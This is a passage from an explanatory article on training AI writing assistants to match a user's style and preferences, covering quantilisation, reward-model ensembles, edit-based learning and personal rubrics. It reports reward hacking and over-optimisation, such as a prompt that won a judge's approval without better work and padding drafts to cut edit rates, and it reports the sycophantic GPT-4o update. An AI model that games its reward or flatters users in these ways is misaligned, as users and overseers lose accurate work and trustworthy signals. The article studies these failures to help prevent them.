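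No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as in an ordinary draw, so the expected harm of any kind is also at most 1/*q* times as large. If one ordinary draft in a thousand is a copied e-mail, then with *q* = 0.1 the user receives a copy at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts.

Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, since it makes no draft more than *n* times as likely. Quantilisation achieves a higher average score for the same limit. If scores follow a bell curve, a draft from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten drafts. A developer can approximate quantilisation by generating 20 drafts and picking one of the best two at random, which keeps the limit at ten and gives an average of 1.64. The improvement over best-of-n selection is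 therefore modest for an assistant that writes only a few drafts per message.

The guarantee holds for one decision at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that, for the user with five habits, the assistant's ordinary drafts contain her habits as often as her real messages do, and the program ranks them by the probability that she wrote them. Drafts with all five habits make up 8 per cent of the total but most of the top tenth, so 78 per cent of the messages she sends would have all five. This is the tenfold increase that the guarantee allows for a single message. But ten such messages in a row would occur about 8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly once in 120 billion without selection. The program could restore the tenfold limit by ranking whole sequences of ten messages, but it would have to write and score very many of them.

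The user's own writing could serve as the trusted distribution, since she sent those texts and few of them should be disastrous. But her old e-mails contain no answer to today's message, so the developer would need to train a model on her texts and trust the model as well as the texts. The limit also depends on her own record. If she regrets one e-mail in 50, a program with *q* = 0.1 may produce such e-mails up to a fifth of the time.

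Ranking drafts from such a model by similarity would also add little, since they already resemble her writing. The highest-scoring tenth would be the most exaggerated. Ranking them by something else, such as how well they answer the message, would make more sense. Her past writing would then determine which drafts are plausible, but the ranking wouldn't favour the most similar ones.

Quantilisation requires a developer to know the score's average error on ordinary drafts, which is easier to find out than the angle in the stopping rule. The forum post *Another view of quantilizers* shows that quantilisation is the cautious choice if the score is accurate on average across the trusted distribution, even if the developer doesn't know where its errors lie. If the average error for ordinary drafts is 0.02, the average overestimate for drafts from the top tenth is at most 0.2. Users can help to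 estimate the average error by judging ordinary drafts, so nobody has to find the rare drafts with the most inflated scores.

### Combining several scores

A draft that scores well because of one score's errors may do badly on another. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points, and tried three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differed. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a much larger model supplied the true reward. Coste and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters.

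With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, using the models' lowest score or penalising their disagreement led to no over-optimisation. Using their average led to some when labels were wrong, because a single model that gives an answer far too high a score can still raise the average. Combining the models improved the final true reward by about 30 per cent with correct labels and about 75 per cent with wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it barely reduced performance.

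Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. Using preferences from real people, they found that combining reward models helped, and helped more when the models had been trained separately from the start than when they shared their early training. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unselected one 85.3 per cent of the time when selection used a single reward model, 87.3 per cent when it used five that shared their early training, and 90 per cent when it used five that didn't.

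But all five models could make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the models' combined score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague sentence is less likely to be wrong.

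Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the reward models' errors cancel out on average, the result approaches that of a perfect reward as more models are added, and halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many models. If the models share a bias, adding more does not remove it, and the result approaches that of the biased reward.

Combining similarity scores built in different ways, such as from word overlap, embeddings and function words, should help against errors peculiar to one of them, although it improved recognition only slightly in earlier tests. To take the lowest of several scores, a developer first has to put them on a common scale, perhaps by ranking each draft among the user's own texts. But all of these scores reward resemblance to what the user wrote before. If she has changed her mind about remote work, a draft defending her old opinion can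 do well on every one of them.

### Copying checks and separate judges

Some faults, such as copying, are easier to test for directly. In the summaries by Eisenstein and colleagues, the longest sequence of characters shared with the source text, with gaps allowed, doubled in length after training on the combined score. A writing assistant's developer could measure the overlap between each draft and the user's old texts in the same way, and also search for exact matches. The limit on overlap should be based on how much the user repeats herself, and a program can then reject drafts above it before ranking the rest.

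Such a check would catch a copied paragraph but might miss a copied sentence in which the model has changed a few words. It would also miss a single outdated fact. Wahi suggests planting canaries, which are test items that reveal a fault by how the system handles them. To test an e-mail assistant, a developer could put an old address in a test history and a new one in the instruction, then count how often the chosen draft gives the old address.

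A separate judge can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored the results with both. A growing gap between the two scores indicates that the language model is exploiting errors in the reward model it was optimised against.

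The gap can still understate the problem if the judges are too alike. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a language model that had not seen those preferences. The language model revealed more over-optimisation. Checking one version of LUAR's similarity scores against another's would therefore be a weak test.

A system tested on new messages also needs a new judge. According to Wahi, new messages can reveal that the system has memorised its test cases, but if the same judge scores them, they won't reveal a trick that works on that judge with any message. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

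Even a good set of judges can miss an important fault. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after its release because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. Lambert recounts that the results of automatic tests had looked good and that users in trials had preferred the new version. Expert testers had remarked that it felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

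### Checking one system

In an invented example, a developer wants to decide how many drafts an e-mail assistant should write before a program picks the one most similar to the user's past mail. The developer collects 1,000 messages from 100 users and has the program choose from 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts. A second program, which uses different features, compares each chosen draft with a randomly picked one and judges which sounds more like the user. The users say whether they would send the chosen draft, without knowing how many drafts it came from.

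| Drafts | Similarity score | Second judge prefers the chosen draft | Long copied passages | Users would send it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 57% | 0% | 66% |
| 16 | 0.56 | 58% | 2% | 66% |
| 64 | 0.59 | 52% | 6% | 57% |

The similarity score rises by the same amount at every step, so on its own it can't show when to stop. Going from one draft to four also improves the second judge's verdict and the users' answers, which suggests a real gain. Going from four to 16 barely improves either and adds some copying. At 64, the similarity score is still rising but both other measures fall, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. The developer should choose four drafts. With 1,000 answers, each percentage in the last column has a margin of error of about three points, or somewhat more because answers from the same user tend to be alike. The fall from 66 to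 57 is therefore unlikely to be chance.

If the second judge's preference instead kept rising while fewer users wanted to send the drafts, the drafts would probably be getting more like the users' writing, and likeness would no longer be what the users wanted. A better similarity score or a larger set of scores wouldn't solve that.

For a model trained on the score, the developer would record the same figures at regular points during training, using the KL divergence instead of the number of drafts. Users should also judge several of their messages together. The developer then needs to test the final choice on new messages, because picking the best row of this table is also a way of optimising for it.

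## Do edits, choices and stated preferences give a better target?

A developer who already asks users whether they would send a draft could go further and replace the similarity score with users' edits, choices and stated preferences. When the assistant drafts the refusal to the supplier, the user may correct the draft, choose it over another, or say beforehand that she wants to stay on good terms. Each of these is evidence about this particular message, which her old e-mails can't provide. But each is also a proxy, and optimising it can go wrong in its own way.

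### Corrections to a draft

If the user replaces "We regret to inform you" with "I'm afraid we'll pass this year", she shows what was wrong with the draft while doing work she had to do anyway. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework called PRELUDE based on this idea. An assistant drafts a text, the user edits it, and the draft is scored by the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn it into the edited version. The assistant tries to keep the total low over many drafts.

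The CIPHER algorithm leaves the language model unchanged and keeps written notes on what the user prefers. For a new task, it finds the past tasks with the most similar embeddings, has the language model merge the notes on those tasks, and adds the result to the prompt. After the user edits the draft, the model writes a short explanation of her edits, such as "informal, no closing", and CIPHER stores it. If she changed very little, CIPHER treats the notes it used as correct and stores those again. She can read and correct the notes.

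In the tests, GPT-4 played a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, the user wanted short, informal e-mails to friends, but a respectful tone and a professional greeting in reports to superiors. Over 200 tasks, the best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 73 per cent for e-mails and 31 per cent for summaries, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Two simpler methods, which inferred one preference for all kinds of document, reduced editing of e-mails by only 14 to 21 per cent and increased editing of summaries by 20 to 35 per cent. Inferring a single preference across several registers can therefore lead to more editing than learning nothing.

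Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit summaries to fit a preference they were assigned. The three left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent when the assistant was given the preference. The test therefore shows that CIPHER can recover an assigned preference, but not that it can recover people's own.

Some of the same researchers later described three ways to train a model on user edits (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*). The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft, or to avoid drafts that need much editing. They tested imitation and preference with simulated users. Thorough users corrected every fault, while partial users corrected only some each time. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, measured as the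 number of changes divided by the length of the draft.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, thorough edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For summaries, imitating partial edits hardly helped, because the model learned to reproduce half-corrected text. Teaching the model only to prefer the edited text to the draft worked for e-mails with both kinds of user, but it made summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Misra and colleagues therefore suggest training several models and gradually favouring the one whose drafts users edit least.

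That rule depends on users continuing to correct what they dislike. A tired user may stop changing "Warm regards" even though she still dislikes it, and writers in earlier studies left many machine-written phrases in their texts. CIPHER would then record "Warm regards" as a confirmed preference. A model trained to imitate edited texts would learn to repeat its own draft, and one trained to minimise the user's edits would get the best possible score for it. Training on preferences between the draft and the edited text is safer in this respect, because comparing two identical texts has no effect on the model.

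Dividing the number of changes by the draft's length creates another loophole. Ten changes give a 100-word draft an edit rate of 0.10 but a 200-word draft a rate of only 0.05, so an assistant could lower the rate by adding sentences that users don't bother to delete.

A developer can check for fatigue by occasionally giving users a draft from the original assistant. Suppose people used to change 20 words per draft and now change 12. If they now change only 13 words in drafts from the original assistant, then seven words of the drop are due to people correcting less, and only one is due to better drafts.

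### Writing samples as evidence of preferences

Edits also depend on the draft. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that a user may leave a draft unedited because it satisfies all of her preferences or just enough of them, and that the draft influences what she ends up writing. They also found that the amount of editing varied widely between drafts based on exactly the same preferences. Their method, PROSE, therefore learns from texts the user wrote without help. Unlike a similarity score, it uses these texts to infer her preferences.

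Suppose the user has written a refusal herself. PROSE then works as follows:

1. It finds up to three of her earlier texts for similar tasks, merges the preferences inferred from them into one description, and has a language model write its own refusal from that description.
2. The model compares its refusal with hers and revises the description to reduce the difference, perhaps by adding "give the reason in one sentence". It then writes a new refusal and compares again, for up to five rounds.
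3. The model splits the descriptions into single preferences and rates, from −2 to 2, how strongly each of her relevant earlier texts supports each preference. PROSE deletes those with a low average.
4. It stores the remaining preferences for later tasks.

GPT-4o played the users in the main tests, and a language model judged how well each text satisfied their hidden preferences. In the table, 0 is the score of an assistant with no information about the user, and 100 is the score of one given the true preferences. Each figure is an average over four language models.

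| Information given to the assistant | Score |
|---|---|
| Description from CIPHER | 40 |
| Description from CIPHER's method with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| Description from PROSE | 73 |
| The user's own texts, without a description | 84 |
| The user's own texts and PROSE's description | 88 |

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points, but about 21 of these came from better prompts, and showing the model the user's texts worked better than PROSE. PROSE's descriptions were also barely closer to the true preferences, scoring 1.49 to CIPHER's 1.46 on a scale where the true preferences scored 3.87. The improvement in the drafts therefore doesn't show that PROSE inferred the users' preferences much more accurately. In a study with 16 people, participants preferred the combination of texts and description to the texts alone 69 per cent of the time.

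The great advantage of a description is that the user can correct it. If she writes short e-mails only because she is always busy, PROSE will infer "keep it short" and all her earlier texts will support that inference, but she can correct it by deleting one line.

PROSE still has some of the weaknesses of similarity scoring, because its second step revises the description until the model's text resembles the user's. In the experiments, this sometimes produced far too specific preferences, such as "include personal details about characters", which the third step then removed.

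### Choices between drafts

An assistant can also show the user two drafts and record which one she picks. Given enough choices, a developer can train a personal reward model to predict them. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether a reward model that predicts choices well also helps to write better text. They used each reward model to guide a language model one token at a time. At every step, the program took the likeliest next tokens and picked the one with the highest value of

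log(probability) + λ × reward,

where λ sets the influence of the reward.

They first measured how often each reward model ranked the preferred text above the rejected one, and how often the combined formula did the same. On a set of summaries, the two accuracies were only weakly related across methods. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Both accuracies come from ranking existing texts, so they don't measure the quality of new ones.

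Rezk and colleagues also had the models write titles for researchers' papers and compared them with the real titles. Reward models that ranked titles more accurately did not lead to better titles, and the rank correlation (tau) between ranking accuracy and title quality was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.15. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the best reward model scored 46.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with 45.5 without personalisation and 48.9 when the prompt included relevant examples of the researcher's preferences. With the smallest language model, the best reward model did slightly better than the examples.

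This result is limited evidence about choices. The study judged quality by word overlap with titles the researchers had written, so it again measured similarity, not satisfaction. The researchers also hadn't rejected any titles. The study paired their titles with real titles of similar papers and treated those as "rejected". The experiment therefore shows that predicting such pairs well doesn't guarantee writing what the user wrote, but it can't show which titles the researchers would have liked.

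It also contains a clear case of over-optimisation. One personal reward model, LoRE-Alt, scored the titles it had guided above the unpersonalised ones 96 per cent of the time. But with the 7-billion-parameter model, the guided titles had an average ROUGE-1 score of 41.1, compared with 45.5 for the unpersonalised titles, although the results varied greatly between training runs. A developer who also used LoRE-Alt to judge the titles would have missed this drop.

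One user's choices may also be too few to learn from. On a data set of preferences about chatbot answers, with about 15 choices per person, a single reward model for everyone predicted choices better than any personal model. On the full test, it was right 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for the best personal model. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of good answers to a user's question, only one of which met that user's criteria. The best model picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time in one subject area. But the models received no information about the user in this test, so the result mainly shows how well a general idea of a good answer can predict what one person wants.

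Even a reward model that predicted every choice correctly would learn whatever makes people choose a text, including flattery. Users in trials preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If the supplier has annoyed the user, she may pick the draft that puts all the blame on him, and regret it when she needs him next year. None of these studies tested whether choices between drafts reward flattery, so how often they do is unknown. A choice also shows only which of two drafts the user prefers, and both may be wrong.

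### What people say they want

A developer could ask users what they like, but their answers may not match their behaviour. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary e-mails and asked which one they would rather have a machine draft a reply to. The e-mails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Each person made 15 choices, or 750 in all, and then ranked the four factors by importance.

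On average, people ranked urgency first, but urgency had practically no relation to their choices. Effort had the strongest relation, with a correlation of 0.597. The researchers then tried to predict the choices with several simple rules.

| Basis of the rule | Weight of urgency | Weight of effort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
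| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The rules based on words and on behaviour differ in accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of the 750 choices. Part of this gap arises because Lai and colleagues derived the behavioural weights from the same choices that the rule then had to predict. A fairer figure is 60.5 per cent, for a program they tested on choices it had not been trained on. People also ranked urgency and effort almost equally (average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18), but the rule based on their answers gave urgency a third more weight. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2 per cent of the time, so none of the rules predicted very much.

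The study was about which e-mails people want help with, not what they want the e-mails to say, but its results are still a reason to be cautious about general settings. When people explained each choice as they made it, they mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of cases, but when they looked back at the end, 66 per cent of them mentioned it. The researchers suggest that stressful, urgent e-mails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds like a more respectable reason for wanting help than a wish to avoid effort. Similarly, a user who ticks "I like direct e-mails" may be describing how she would like to see herself.

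She doesn't need to understand her own habits to give an instruction for one message, such as "Turn him down, but leave the door open for next year", and the instruction includes a purpose that may appear nowhere in her past writing. It can still be incomplete, because people often discover what they want only when they see a draft. An assistant can also take it too far. If a program rewarded drafts for leaving the door open, the highest-scoring draft might promise the supplier a contract.

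### Criteria for one user

A rubric, or list of criteria for judging a text, can turn a vague wish into questions that a language model can answer about each draft, such as "Does it leave room for future business?" *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) first has a model list what any good answer to a question should contain. The model then reorders the list and adds to it according to the user's preferences, and scores answers against the result. In a test with four answers per question, where a user who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish, PREF identified the right answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. For the three models where a comparison was available, a simple reminder to consider the preference achieved 84 to 91 per cent. Applying a known preference to ready-made answers is therefore fairly easy, but it is harder to find out which preferences apply to the message being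 written.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, try to learn the criteria from the user's history. Their system, PARL, generates criteria from some of the user's texts and keeps the ones those texts consistently meet. In training, it receives a higher reward if another text by the user meets the criteria better than machine imitations do.

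An early variant shows why the comparison with imitations is necessary. Its reward depended only on how well the user's own text met the criteria, so it learned to write criteria that almost anything would meet. On Amazon reviews, every real review passed, and so did every review from a model that knew nothing about the user. With the full reward, 93 per cent of real reviews passed, compared with 27 per cent of the unpersonalised ones, but so did 90.5 per cent of the best imitations.

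But Qiu and colleagues test whether the user could have written a text, not whether she would want it, so PARL is still a similarity score, though one with readable reasons. If all her past refusals were blunt, "states the refusal in the first sentence" would be a good criterion for PARL even though it would be wrong for the e-mail to the supplier.

The user could avoid this by writing or correcting the criteria herself. *iRULER* (2026), a paper on revising texts with user-defined rubrics, cites research showing that people make more use of feedback when they have a say in the criteria. It also notes that users usually have to judge by intuition whether such criteria are any good. Writing criteria for a two-line e-mail would take longer than writing the e-mail, so this makes sense mainly for important letters or for kinds of message that she sends often.

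### Asking real users

Most of the results above come from simulated users or texts people had written for other reasons. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalisation on 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 people, with three hired annotators as judges. Language models often inferred too much from the conversations, for example that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. The models also judged 40 to 60 per cent of the facts about a person to be relevant to a new request, while each annotator chose only about 20 per cent.

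In the last part of the study, five models received only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. All the language models used as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and several favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators hardly cared about such mentions. An assistant optimised for one of those judges could learn to mention the user's interests without adapting anything else.

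Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.325, so much of the difficulty may come from real differences in taste, which no single reward model can reproduce. The annotators were rating answers from other people's conversations, and the researchers write that the people who held the conversations should ideally be the judges. They conclude in the Language Interaction Lab's summary for general readers, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, that knowing what makes an answer better for someone "probably requires asking you".

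Asking users about a sample of their drafts can be enough to evaluate a system, and asking about every draft would take too much of their time. Suppose 100 users each write 40 e-mails a working day and answer one question, "Is this what you wanted to send?", about two of them chosen at random. After a week, the developer has 1,000 answers, enough for a good estimate of the overall share of good drafts. But each user has given only ten answers, which leaves a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for any one person. The developer can therefore choose between two versions of an assistant long before they can tell which version suits a particular user.

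Her answers can mislead too. She may click "yes" to get rid of the question, or approve a draft that turns out badly once the supplier has read it. An assistant trained on these answers may learn to write drafts that look good at a glance. Asking her again about a few e-mails a week later would reveal some of these mistakes, though by then she may have forgotten what she wanted to achieve.

An instruction can shape the first draft, but an edit or a verdict comes after that draft is written, so it mainly helps with later ones.

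| Signal | Cost to the user | What it reveals about this text | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | None beyond the corrections she needs anyway | Which faults she noticed and cared enough to fix | Fatigue looks like approval |
| Her own writing samples | None if they already exist | Only what carries over from earlier texts | Habits pass for preferences |
| Choices between drafts | Reading at least two drafts | Which of them she likes better | Flattery may win, and both drafts may be wrong |
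| General statements of preference | A few questions, once | Little, unless this message is typical | People misjudge what drives their choices |
| Instruction for this message | A sentence or two each time | Its purpose and what matters to her about it | Incomplete, or followed too literally |
| Criteria learned from her history | None, or a quick check of the list | Whether it has her usual features | Rejects a text that is rightly different |
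| Criteria she writes herself | Several minutes | Whether it meets the demands she thought of | Leaves out what she didn't think of |
| Her verdict on a draft | One question per draft | Whether she accepts it now | Hasty approval, later regret |
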